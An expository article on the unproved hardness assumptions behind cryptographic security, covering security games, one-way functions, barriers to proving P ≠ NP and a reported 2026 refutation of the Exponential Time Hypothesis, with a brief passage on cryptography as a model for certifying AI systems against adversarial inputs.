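# The unproven assumptions behind cryptographic security, and cryptography as a model for AI guarantees

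## What does a cryptographic security guarantee promise?

Cryptography is the study of methods for protecting information from people who try to read it or tamper with it. For most of its history it meant secret writing for diplomats and armies. It now also covers digital signatures, electronic voting and joint computation among parties who distrust one another. Billions of people rely on it every day when they open a web page or unlock a phone. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, describes the field as building systems that keep working as intended even when someone maliciously tries to make them deviate.

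Older ciphers had little behind them except their inventors' confidence. A modern scheme normally comes with a guarantee that no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can break it, except with a probability too small to matter. This includes attackers who use methods nobody has thought of yet. The guarantee depends on mathematical conjectures that nobody has proved and on devices behaving as the mathematics assumes.

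### Encryption, keys and Kerckhoffs's principle

An encryption scheme has three procedures. Key generation produces a random key, encryption uses the key to turn a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext), and decryption turns the ciphertext back into the plaintext. Goldreich's *On the Use of Complexity in Cryptography* distinguishes two kinds of encryption. In private-key encryption, the correspondents agree on a secret key beforehand. In public-key encryption, the receiver generates a pair of keys, publishes the one for encrypting and keeps the one for decrypting. This lets strangers send the receiver secret messages, but it also gives the attacker the encryption key.

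In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher system. The second was that the system should not need to be secret and could fall into enemy hands without harm. By the system he meant the tables, code books and mechanical devices; the key still had to stay hidden. He reasoned that an army has to give its cipher system to many people, any of whom could be captured in battle. He also had a low opinion of the systems then in use, and described a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer deciphered the dispatch within a few hours.

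In its modern form, Kerckhoffs' principle holds that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge (Petitcolas, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, 2023). Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it more briefly: "the enemy knows the system." The defender's only advantage over the attacker is then knowing the key, which is a random string.

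### What counts as a break

Proving a scheme secure requires first defining what would count as breaking it. The field has settled on the requirement that an attacker cannot compute any function of the plaintext from the ciphertext. Katz and Lindell's *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, a standard textbook, explains why the weaker definitions that students usually propose are inadequate. If the only requirement were that no attacker can find the key, a scheme that ignored its key and sent the plaintext unchanged would qualify. Requiring that no attacker can recover the whole plaintext is better, but it would still allow a scheme to reveal nine tenths of an employment contract, possibly including the salary. Even a scheme that hides every character might reveal whether the salary is above or below $100,000.

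*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) defines an encryption scheme as semantically secure if whatever an attacker can efficiently compute about the plaintext with the ciphertext, it can also efficiently compute without it. One motivating case was a card game played over the telephone, where leaking a card's colour spoils the game even if the card itself stays hidden.

### The two-message game

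Textbooks usually state semantic security in an equivalent form that is easier to work with, as a security game. This is a precisely defined contest between an attacker and a scheme, and its winning condition defines what a break is. The attacker, or adversary, may be any algorithm within the permitted computing power. The challenger defends the scheme by following a fixed procedure. Wu's *Cryptographic Definitions* and Shoup's *Sequences of Games* (2004) present the game with small variations. For private-key encryption, it runs as follows.

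1. The challenger draws a key at random.
2. The adversary submits two messages of equal length, m0 and m1, which it may choose as it likes.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to pick one of the two, encrypts it under the key and sends back the ciphertext.
4. The adversary, which has seen neither the key nor the coin, guesses which message the ciphertext contains.

An adversary that ignores the ciphertext wins half the time. An adversary's advantage is how much better it does than this guessing. Shoup measures it as the distance between the probability of winning and 1/2. Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, use |p1 − p0|, where p1 is the probability that the adversary answers "m1" when the ciphertext contains m1, and p0 is the probability that it answers "m1" when the ciphertext contains m0. The adversary wins with probability ½·p1 + ½·(1 − p0), which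 equals ½ + ½·(p1 − p0), so the second measure is twice the first and the choice between them makes no substantive difference.

The adversary only has to tell two messages apart, and the easier its task, the more a scheme must hide to defeat it. Any leak that an attacker can exploit efficiently is therefore a way to win the game. Boneh and Shoup give the example of a cipher that leaks the parity of the message, meaning whether its binary form has an odd or an even number of ones. The adversary submits one message of each parity, reads the parity off the ciphertext and wins every time, with advantage 1. In the case of the leaky employment contract, the adversary can win the same way by submitting two versions padded to equal length, with salaries on either side of $100,000.

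The exception is message length, which the guarantee does not cover because the rules require the two messages to be equally long. Boneh and Shoup acknowledge that this permits real attacks. They cite Chen and colleagues, who showed that the lengths of encrypted messages can reveal a good deal about what a user types into an online tax-filing service. Most deployed encryption is not designed to hide length.

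In the public-key version, the adversary also receives the encryption key, so it can encrypt m0 and m1 itself. If encryption always turned the same message into the same ciphertext, the adversary could tell which message was encrypted by comparing its own ciphertexts with the one it was given. Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts.

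Real attackers often have more to work with than a single ciphertext, so Wu defines stronger games that give the adversary more power. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the adversary may submit as many pairs of messages as it likes. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, it may also ask the challenger to decrypt ciphertexts, other than the ones the challenger made for it. In the game for signature schemes, the adversary wins by producing a valid signature on a message it never asked the challenger to sign. Each guarantee applies to one particular game, so even if a scheme is proved secure in a weak game, an attacker with the powers of a stronger one may be able to break it immediately.

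### Efficient adversaries and negligible probabilities

An adversary with unlimited time can defeat any scheme that protects long messages with a short key by trying every key. (The one-time pad withstands even this adversary, but its key must be as long as the message.) An adversary with limited time may still guess the right key on the first try. The definition therefore covers only adversaries with bounded running time and allows a tiny probability of failure. Cryptographers make these two limits precise either asymptotically or concretely.

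The asymptotic approach treats a scheme as a family with one member for each value of a security parameter n, which one can think of as the key length. An efficient adversary is any algorithm, deterministic or randomized, whose running time is bounded by some polynomial in n. The legitimate users must also run in polynomial time, but Goldreich points out that their polynomial is fixed and small, while the adversary's may be arbitrarily large.

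A probability is negligible if it eventually falls below the inverse of every polynomial. In symbols, f(n) is negligible if for every constant c there is some N such that f(n) < 1/n^c for all n > N. The functions 2^−n and 2^−√n both qualify, although the first stays below 1/n^5 from n = 23 and the second only from about n = 3,500. Cryptographers use this definition because a negligible probability stays negligible when the adversary repeats its attack any polynomial number of times, and an efficient adversary can't make more attempts than that.

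These definitions make for clean theorems, but they match practical security only loosely, as Boneh and Shoup warn. The function 1/n^100 is not negligible, yet at n = 128 it equals 2^−700, which is too small to matter in practice. The opposite mismatch is more dangerous, because a scheme can be asymptotically secure and still be easy to break at the key length someone chooses. Katz and Lindell imagine an asymptotically secure scheme that an adversary can break with probability 2^40·2^−n by running for n^3 minutes. At n = 40, the attack takes six weeks and always succeeds. At n = 50, it takes three months and succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. The attack becomes hopeless only at much larger values, such as n = 500. The asymptotic guarantee means that some key length is long enough, but it doesn't specify which.

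It does explain why faster computers need not favour the attacker. In another of Katz and Lindell's invented examples, honest users spend 10^6·n^2 processor cycles, while an attacker spends 10^8·n^4 cycles for a success probability of at most 2^(−n/2). On 2 GHz machines with n = 80, the users wait 3.2 seconds, and the attacker works for about three weeks for a chance of at most 2^−40. If everyone's machines become four times as fast, the users can double n to 160 and still wait 3.2 seconds, but the attacker needs more than 13 weeks for a chance of at most 2^−80. The users' work grows only polynomially with n while the attacker's chance of success shrinks exponentially, so faster hardware favours the users, provided that they move to longer keys.

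### A 128-bit key in numbers

The concrete approach gives explicit figures instead of limits. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if every adversary that runs for at most t steps breaks it with probability at most ε. Users ultimately want to know these figures, though Katz and Lindell caution that they are hard to establish and easy to misread. For instance, a bound for a five-year attack implies nothing about a ten-year attack.

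A private-key cipher with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible keys, all equally likely. An adversary that tries 2^80 different keys finds the right one with probability 2^80/2^128 = 2^−48, or about one in 280 trillion. In the two-message game, it would decrypt the ciphertext under each candidate key and look for m0 or m1. If it finds the right key, it wins; otherwise it guesses and has a ½ chance of being right. Its probability of winning is therefore ½ + 2^−49, which is an advantage of 2^−48 on Boneh and Shoup's measure.

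An attacker would need enormous effort to get even that slim chance. Boneh and Shoup suggest 10,000 computers running for ten years as an upper limit for a patient and well-financed attacker. At four billion operations per second each, those computers would perform roughly 2^73 operations, about a hundredth of 2^80. A machine that tested 10^18 keys per second could test 2^80 keys in two weeks, but it would need about ten trillion years to test all 2^128.

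The arithmetic is exact for an adversary that guesses keys. But for the ciphers in use, cryptographers assume without proof that no cleverer strategy does substantially better. Katz and Lindell write that modern private-key schemes "are generally assumed" to offer almost optimal security of this kind.

Cryptographers summarize such figures as bits of security. A scheme has k bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^k operations. A good private-key cipher with a 128-bit key has about 128 bits of security, but public-key schemes need longer keys to reach the same level. *Open questions* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives two examples. The best known attack on the elliptic-curve form of Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method by which two parties agree on a secret over a public line, takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so 128 bits of security requires n =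 256. For factoring an n-bit number, the exponent grows only roughly as the cube root of n, so keys that depend on factoring run to thousands of bits. A (t, ε) bound covers all attacks, including undiscovered ones, whereas bits of security reflect only what cryptanalysis, the search for attacks, has found so far, and the number drops if somebody finds a better attack.

### Where the probability lies

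Written out in full, the promise of semantic security has a definite order:

*For every efficient adversary, the probability that it wins the game, taken over the random key and the coin tosses, exceeds 1/2 by at most a negligible amount.*

The statement first specifies the adversary with the words "for every", so it is not limited to likely or typical attackers. Katz and Lindell call this the arbitrary adversary principle: a definition may limit an attacker's powers but may assume nothing about how the attacker uses them. Goldreich argues for it on the grounds that the adversary acts after the designers have finished and will look for attacks they did not envision. The adversary will also deliberately push the system into untypical states, so intuitions about the usual environment are worthless.

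The definition fixes the adversary first and then takes the probability over the key and the encryption procedure's random choices, all of which the defender draws. (The adversary may make random choices too, but these are part of its strategy.) The guarantee therefore covers every efficient adversary, but only on average over keys. No scheme could guarantee that every efficient adversary fails for each particular key, because for any key there is a trivial program that has that key written into it and always wins. The weaker guarantee is possible only because the adversary has to settle on a strategy without knowing the outcome of the defender's draw.

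The guarantee also holds for the worst messages, since the adversary picks them. Goldwasser and Micali objected to earlier public-key schemes because a function that is hard to invert on a random number may still be easy to invert on English sentences, which real messages resemble far more. Their own proof covers messages with any probability distribution.

Passing a test on sampled inputs supports a different kind of claim. If an engineer runs a system on a million inputs drawn at random from some collection and sees no failure, the engineer can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the system fails on fewer than about three in a million inputs from that collection. But an attacker can choose any input. Suppose a program fails on exactly one 128-bit input. A trillion random tests would find the fault with a probability of about 2^−88, while an attacker who has read the design, as Kerckhoffs's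 principle allows, and worked out the trigger needs only one attempt. Hiring experts to attack the system helps, but their failure is evidence mainly about attackers who think as they do. No number of passed tests can establish a cryptographic guarantee. Boneh and Shoup go further and write that no amount of unit testing will uncover a vulnerability in a cryptosystem, which is too strong if taken literally, since tests do catch some blunders.

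Both kinds of claim involve an average, but they differ in who controls the distribution once the system is in use. The tester chooses the distribution of inputs during testing, but an attacker can later choose any inputs they like. The defender still controls the distribution of keys, as long as their random number generator works.

### What the promise depends on

A claim about every efficient adversary covers infinitely many algorithms, so nobody can verify it by trying them all. Cryptographers instead derive it from a hardness assumption, an unproved claim that no efficient algorithm solves some stated problem. They do this with a reduction, a procedure that would turn any successful attack into a solution of that problem. Goldwasser and Micali assumed that it is hard to decide whether a number is a square modulo a large composite number whose factors are secret. If somebody found a fast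 way to decide this, their scheme would be useless, even though their theorem would still be true.

The other condition is a faithful implementation. The adversary in the game sees only ciphertexts and whatever else the rules allow, but a physical device may leak more information. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes with sound proofs that engineers built into smart cards. Attackers measured how the cards' power consumption fluctuated during encryption and used the measurements to work out the key. The definition and proof were correct, but the game did not include this side channel. Boneh and Shoup warn that a single programming mistake can also leave the most secure system completely insecure.

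People who hope to certify AI systems look to cryptography as a precedent. Certification here means a justified claim that a system will not fail in a stated way against any adversary in a stated class. For a language model, the claim might be that nobody using less than a given amount of computation can find an input that makes the model produce working instructions for a chemical weapon, except with some tiny stated probability. Testing cannot establish this because, as Goldreich points out for ciphers, the attacker can choose an attack after the testing is done. Cryptographers make claims of this form about products in daily use without listing the possible attacks in advance. To do the same, an AI developer would have to write down the game, define "working instructions" as precisely as cryptographers define a correct guess between m0 and m1, and find something to serve as the key.

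## What has to be assumed, and why has it not been proved?

A security game defines what counts as a break. To build a scheme that withstands attack, cryptographers also need a task that honest users can do quickly and attackers cannot undo. The weakest assumption that gives them such a task is that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on randomly chosen inputs.

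### One-way functions

A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but every efficient adversary has only a negligible chance of winning the following game. The challenger picks a random n-bit string x and sends f(x) to the adversary. The adversary wins if it returns any string x′ with f(x′) = f(x), even if x′ differs from x.

Multiplication is the usual candidate for a one-way function. A computer can multiply two random 1,000-bit primes almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a feasible amount of time.

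One-way functions are enough for much of cryptography. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby (1999) showed in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* how to stretch a short random string into a long one that no efficient adversary can tell from a truly random string. Private-key encryption follows from this, and Rompel (1990) built digital signatures from any one-way function.

The same tools cannot exist without one-way functions. In a signature scheme, for example, key generation turns random bits into a secret signing key and a public verification key. An attacker who could invert the map from random bits to public key could find bits that produce the victim's public key, run key generation on them, and obtain a signing key whose signatures verify under the victim's public key. So in any secure signature scheme, this map must be a one-way function.

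### Why P ≠ NP is necessary but not sufficient

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If P equals NP, one-way functions do not exist. To invert f on an output y, an attacker asks whether some x beginning with 0 satisfies f(x) = y. This is an NP question, because anyone can check a proposed x by computing f. If the answer is yes, the attacker records a 0, and otherwise a 1. Repeating this for each remaining bit gives a complete n-bit preimage after n questions.

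The converse argument fails because P ≠ NP is a statement about worst-case hardness. If it is true, every efficient algorithm fails on some instances of an NP-complete problem, but those instances might be so rare that they never come up in practice. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, because users' keys are drawn at random. In factoring, for example, the difficulty depends on how the numbers are chosen. Half of all whole numbers are even, so a random number often has an obvious factor, and cryptographers have to use random products of two large primes instead. The knapsack cipher was based on an NP-hard problem, but attackers only had to solve the special instances that the cipher produced.

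Average-case hardness alone is not enough, because the user also has to know the answer to the hard problem, which serves as the key. With a one-way function f, the user can pick x first and then publish f(x). But an NP problem might be hard on random instances even if there is no way to generate an instance together with its solution.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Russell Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five imaginary worlds in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995). He illustrated them with a story about the young Gauss's schoolteacher, who wants to embarrass the gifted boy with a problem he can't solve.

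| World | What is true there | Cryptography that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something equally useful to an attacker | Only schemes that need no hardness assumption |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Only schemes that need no hardness assumption |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Only schemes that need no hardness assumption |
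| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Private-key encryption, signatures, pseudorandom generators |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | All of the above, and secret messages between strangers |

In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but the teacher needs about as long to find one as Gauss needs to solve it. In Pessiland, the teacher can find problems that Gauss can't solve, but he can't show the class the answers afterwards. In Minicrypt, he can do both. In Cryptomania, the teacher and a favourite pupil can agree on a problem by talking aloud in class, and they will both know the answer but Gauss won't, even though he heard everything they said.

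Most cryptographers work as though they live in Cryptomania. A proof that one-way functions exist would rule out the first three worlds but would leave Minicrypt open. Impagliazzo and Rudich showed in 1989 that no construction can yield key exchange if it treats the one-way function as a black box, only feeding it inputs and reading the outputs. Public-key cryptography therefore seems to need problems with more structure, such as factoring, and structure can also help an attacker. In the 1970s, Ralph Merkle described a protocol that works without this structure, in which two strangers each take about n steps to agree on a secret that takes an eavesdropper about n² steps to find. For n equal to a billion, the eavesdropper has to work a billion times as hard as the users, which is a useful gap but far from an exponential one.

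### Natural proofs

Any proof that one-way functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP, so it would have to overcome the obstacles that have stopped people from proving P ≠ NP. One of these obstacles comes from cryptography.

Complexity theorists often try to prove P ≠ NP by showing that some NP problem can't be solved by circuits of polynomial size, where a circuit is a fixed network of logic gates. Razborov and Rudich observed in *Natural Proofs* (1997) that the known lower bounds for restricted circuits followed a common plan. The prover finds a property that a fair share of all functions have, but no function with a small circuit has. One can test for this property in time polynomial in the size of the function's truth table, which lists its outputs on all 2^n n-bit inputs.

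Such a test would break strong cryptography. A sufficiently hard one-way function yields a family of pseudorandom functions, each chosen by a short key and computed by a small circuit, which attackers cannot distinguish from random functions. But an attacker who holds a function's truth table could use the test to tell them apart, because a random function passes fairly often and a pseudorandom one never does, since it has a small circuit.

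The attack takes time 2^O(n), so the argument needs pseudorandom functions that can withstand attacks of that length. Suppose that with a k-bit key they withstand attacks of 2^(k^ε) steps, for some constant ε > 0. Setting k = n^(2/ε) keeps the circuits polynomial in size, but the functions now withstand attacks of 2^(n²) steps, far more than the test takes. So if cryptography this strong exists, no natural proof can show that NP problems lack small circuits. *The Oracle Derandomization Hypothesis is False (And More) Assuming No Natural Proofs* (2025) words this as the claim that it is hard to certify that a random truth table has high circuit complexity.

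The barrier applies to a method of proof, not to the conjecture itself. Ryan Williams got around it in 2011 when he proved that NEXP, a class much larger than NP, contains problems that small circuits of a certain restricted type cannot solve. Nobody has extended such a technique to general circuits and NP.

### Could P ≠ NP be enough after all?

If someone proved P ≠ NP, cryptographers would then want a reduction that turns any inverter for some function f into an algorithm that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem. With such a reduction, f would be one-way, provided that NP-complete problems are also hard for randomized algorithms. There is good evidence that such a reduction cannot be of the usual kind.

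The argument is easiest to follow for a reduction that prepares all its questions in advance, where each question looks like a random instance of some average-case NP problem. A verifier who wants to be convinced that a formula has no solution runs the reduction and passes its questions to a powerful but untrustworthy prover. When the prover says that an instance has a solution, the verifier demands the solution and checks it. A false "no" is harder to catch, but if the verifier knows beforehand what fraction of random instances have solutions, it can detect a prover who says "no" too often. The reduction would thus give short, checkable proofs that formulas have no solution, and theorists strongly doubt that such proofs exist in general.

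Feigenbaum and Fortnow worked out this simple case in 1993. *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) extended it to all non-adaptive reductions, which fix every question before receiving any answer. If such a reduction existed for an NP-complete problem, the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on NP, would collapse to its third level.

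Akavia, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Moshkovitz (2006) studied one-way functions and reached a similar conclusion for non-adaptive reductions. They also claimed a result for adaptive reductions, whose queries can depend on earlier answers. This result covered functions for which one can verify how many preimages an output has. They retracted the claim in 2010 after finding a gap in the proof, and Bogdanov and Brzuska proved it in 2015. Adaptive reductions to functions without this property remain possible, as do proofs that examine the inverter's code instead of only querying it. For certain lattice problems, worst-case hardness does imply average-case hardness, but those problems are probably not NP-hard.

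### Levin's universal function and the Liu–Pass theorem

Although nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, Leonid Levin wrote down a specific function in the 1980s that is one-way if any function is.

1. List all programs in a fixed order.
2. Cut an input of n² bits into n blocks of n bits each.
3. Run program number i on block number i for n² steps, and record zeros if it has not finished.
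4. Output all n results together.

Suppose one program on the list computes a one-way function within the time limit. (A slower function can be made fast enough by padding its input with bits that it copies to the output, since the time limit grows with the input.) Inverting the whole output requires inverting that program's block. An attacker who could invert the whole output could therefore also invert the one-way function, by generating the other blocks at random.

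Levin's function is impractical because it only runs the good program once n reaches that program's position on the list, and a 1,000-bit program could be near position 2^1000. But it does show that one-way functions exist if and only if a single explicit, though artificial, function is hard to invert.

In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020), Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass found a natural problem with the same status. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a polynomial in the length of x. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if computing K^t is mildly hard on average. This means that for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm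 gets K^t wrong on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings, once n is large enough.

One half of the proof is short and uses a function whose input is a length ℓ and a program, and whose output is ℓ together with whatever the first ℓ bits of the program print within t steps. Anyone with an inverter for this function can compute K^t(x) by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inverter finds a program that prints x. The inverter may fail on rare outputs, but a random input to the function produces each n-bit string with a probability not much below 2^−n, so the method still works on nearly all random strings.

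An algorithm that always answers "n" is within about log n of the truth for most strings. By the theorem, cryptography therefore depends on how hard it is to correct the small error that remains. No one has proved that this is hard.

### What needs no assumption

Some guarantees hold even if P = NP. The one-time pad adds a random key to the message bit by bit, and Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that the ciphertext then reveals nothing about the message, however much computing power the attacker has. He also proved that any perfectly secret scheme needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. With fewer keys, decrypting a ciphertext under every key would never produce some of the messages, so an attacker could rule them out. The correspondents therefore need a fresh key as long as everything they send. To send two gigabytes, they must first share two gigabytes of key by some other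 safe route.

Authentication, which lets two parties detect forged messages, needs only a short shared key and no hardness assumption, as Wegman and Carter showed in 1981. In the simplest version, a and b are secret random numbers modulo a prime p, the message m is also a number modulo p, and the sender attaches the tag a·m + b mod p. A forger who sees one message with its tag learns nothing about a, because for every possible a there is exactly one b that fits. All p tags are therefore equally likely for any different message, and a forgery succeeds with probability 1/p. If p is near 2^128, that probability is about 2^-128, however much computing power the forger has.

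For a message of L blocks, the sender can use the blocks as coefficients of a polynomial in a, which raises the upper bound on the forger's chance of success to L/p. The parties can keep the same a but need a new b for every message. Deployed systems usually generate b with a cipher, which saves key material but makes security depend on a hardness assumption again.

Pseudorandomness can also be proved without assumptions when the adversary has little memory. Noam Nisan (1992), in *Pseudorandom Generators for Space-Bounded Computation*, constructed a generator that turns a seed of about S·log R bits into R bits that look random to every machine that has S bits of memory and reads them once from left to right. The generator reuses randomness. After the machine has read the first half of the string, its memory holds at most S bits about that half, so the generator can scramble the half with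 a randomly chosen hash function and present the result as the second half. Repeating this step at each scale produces a long string from a short seed.

This result is proved for every adversary in a stated class, but it does not provide encryption in the usual sense. Nisan's seed is longer than the machine's memory, so the user needs more memory than the attacker. Cryptographers want a procedure that needs few resources to run and withstands attackers with far more.

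Work on this kind of machine led to one of the main unconditional results of 2026. L is the class of problems that a deterministic machine can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length, enough for a few counters and pointers. BPL is the corresponding class for machines that may also toss coins and make occasional errors. Nisan's methods had led to deterministic simulations of BPL that use somewhat more than logarithmic memory. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that L = BPL, one of 372 results by the count in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Coin tosses therefore add no power to computation with logarithmic memory. The theorem does not apply to attackers with ordinary computers, which have far more memory.

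### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis said

Without proofs, people believe hardness assumptions largely because many capable researchers have looked for fast algorithms and found none. A belief with that kind of support turned out to be false later in October 2026.

The problem was 3-SAT. Given a list of clauses, each containing at most three variables or their negations, such as "x1 or not x2 or x3", the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Trying all assignments of n variables takes 2^n attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that an algorithm can reduce the exponent by at most a constant factor. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives the original form: there is a constant c > 0 such that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn), up to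 a factor polynomial in the length of the formula.

ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, which only means that 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time. A running time of 2^√n would be compatible with P ≠ NP but not with ETH.

Known algorithms seemed to support the hypothesis, because researchers kept finding smaller constants in the exponent but no method that drove the constant to zero. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985, whose running time grows as the golden ratio to the power n, or about 2^(0.694n). By 2019, the best randomized algorithms had reached roughly 1.307^n, or 2^(0.386n).

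ETH was also useful. Theorists derived hundreds of lower bounds from it, many of which matched the best known algorithms. For instance, it implies that the obvious way of looking for k mutually connected points in a network of n points, which takes about n^k steps, is essentially the best possible. These matches made ETH and the bounds derived from it look right.

The complexity theorist Bill Gasarch published an old draft explaining why he believed various conjectures of this sort in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). For P ≠ NP, he lists the long history of failed attempts, which he does not regard as mathematical evidence. He finds it more persuasive that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. He regrets that some narrower conjectures have no such support. ETH has less of this support than P ≠ NP, since an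 algorithm could refute ETH and still leave most of NP as hard as before.

### The refutation

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that not only decides whether a formula has a solution but counts all its solutions. For clauses of any fixed width, it takes time

*2^O(n · log log n / √log n)*,

up to a polynomial factor. The fraction log log n / √log n tends to zero, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every constant c, and ETH is false. Anthropic released its own refutation on the same day.

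OpenAI published a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean theorem has a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Either bound refutes ETH. A proof checker does not verify that the formal statement expresses the intended result, so Stefan Szeider of TU Wien examined the statement and reports in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it does.

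OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. For ETH, the experts were Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams. Their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* explained their role and invited other theorists to take part. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) named the three as reviewers and concluded that the hypothesis "is toast".

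Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a shorter, simplified version of the proof. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, the co-author of the Kolmogorov complexity theorem, posted an elementary 18-page proof. The main ideas were their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and formalize sketches, according to the statement on AI use reproduced in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026).

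### How the algorithm works

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one form of the method with a small example. Of the eight assignments to three variables, five satisfy both "x1 or x2" and "x2 or x3". Because the clauses share x2, one cannot get this number by counting the solutions of each separately and multiplying, as one could if they had no variable in common.

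The algorithm introduces a parameter T and replaces x2 in the second clause with (1 − T)·x2 + T·x3. Each clause becomes a polynomial that equals 1 when its inputs satisfy it and 0 when they don't. Multiplying these polynomials and summing over all eight assignments gives 5 − 2T. At T = 0, the sum is 5, the number of solutions of the original formula. At T = 1, the second clause depends only on x3, so the formula splits into a part with three solutions and a part with one, and the sum is 3 × 1 = 3. Because the sum is linear in T, its value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 are enough to calculate its value of 5 at T = 0.

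A large formula gives a polynomial of higher degree, and the algorithm needs its values and rates of change at several settings of T where the formula nearly splits into separate groups of variables. The algorithm cannot cut every connection between the groups, so it represents the remaining connections with a few numerical summaries and tries every combination of their values. Smaller groups are faster to search but require more summaries, and using fewer settings of T requires more rates of change, which take a lot of computation. OpenAI's construction keeps the work for all of these steps well below 2^n at once. The group size is a shrinking fraction of n, so the algorithm does not need to search any fixed proportion of the variables exhaustively.

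### At what size does it help?

The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider worked out from its parameters that the version with the best bound tries every assignment whenever the formula has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 decimal digits. The other version, which OpenAI presents in the main text, does the same up to 2^(10^10) variables.

Dias and Lima asked when the proved time bound falls below 2^n, which is a different threshold. The answer depends on the constant hidden in the O notation, which OpenAI did not state. If the constant were 2, the general bound would beat brute force beyond about 10^32 variables. If it were 3, that would happen beyond about 10^126 variables, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, Dias and Lima extracted the actual constants and found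 that the proof guarantees an improvement only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

For 3-SAT, an older algorithm that runs in 1.307^n time is also much faster than brute force. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the bound would overtake that algorithm only at around 10^79 variables.

### What follows for P versus NP and for one-way functions

P versus NP remains open. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would need an exponent proportional to log n, and the new algorithm's exponent is still nearly n. The algorithm also does little for the rest of NP. Computational Complexity points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Bringing every NP problem below exponential time this way would require a far faster 3-SAT algorithm, whose exponent grows more slowly than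 n^ε for every constant ε > 0.

Most of the lower bounds that theorists derived from ETH survive with small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to a hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990, that for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability on formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)). The new algorithms do not contradict this. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into an instance of another problem with size N of about s^b, the older hypothesis rules out algorithms for that problem running in time 2^(N^(1/b−ε)). For finding a route through every point of a planar network, b is 2, so the excluded running time changes from 2^o(√n) to 2^(n^(1/2−ε)). Some precision is lost, since the older hypothesis is too weak to separate running times of 2^k and 2^(k log k).

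Brunner and colleagues also list weaker hypotheses to fall back on if this one fails. The list ends with P = NP, in which case they suggest studying the exponent of the polynomial.

The direct damage to cryptography is small. ETH was a claim about worst-case hardness, and even before the algorithm appeared, nobody knew how to derive one-way functions from it. The algorithm doesn't threaten deployed ciphers either. For a cipher with a 128-bit key and a circuit of 10,000 gates, expressing the key search as a 3-SAT formula takes roughly one variable per gate. Trying every key takes 2^128 attempts, so to match that, the algorithm's exponent would have to be about 1.3 percent of the number of variables. With a hidden constant of 1, the formula for its running time gives about 73 percent, or more than 2^7000 steps.

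The refutation does rule out the most optimistic form of one-way function. Computational Complexity reports Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that the result carries over to nondeterministic Turing machines, the machines that define NP. A deterministic machine can simulate T steps of a nondeterministic one in time 2^o(T). Combined with the bit-by-bit inversion described earlier, this means that if a multitape Turing machine computes a function in linear time, an attacker can invert it in time 2^o(n). Such functions therefore cannot be exponentially hard to invert, though some theorists might have hoped they were. Inverting them may still require time 2^(n^0.99), which is far beyond any polynomial, and functions that take longer to compute may be even harder to invert.

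## What does a security proof establish, and where can it fall short?

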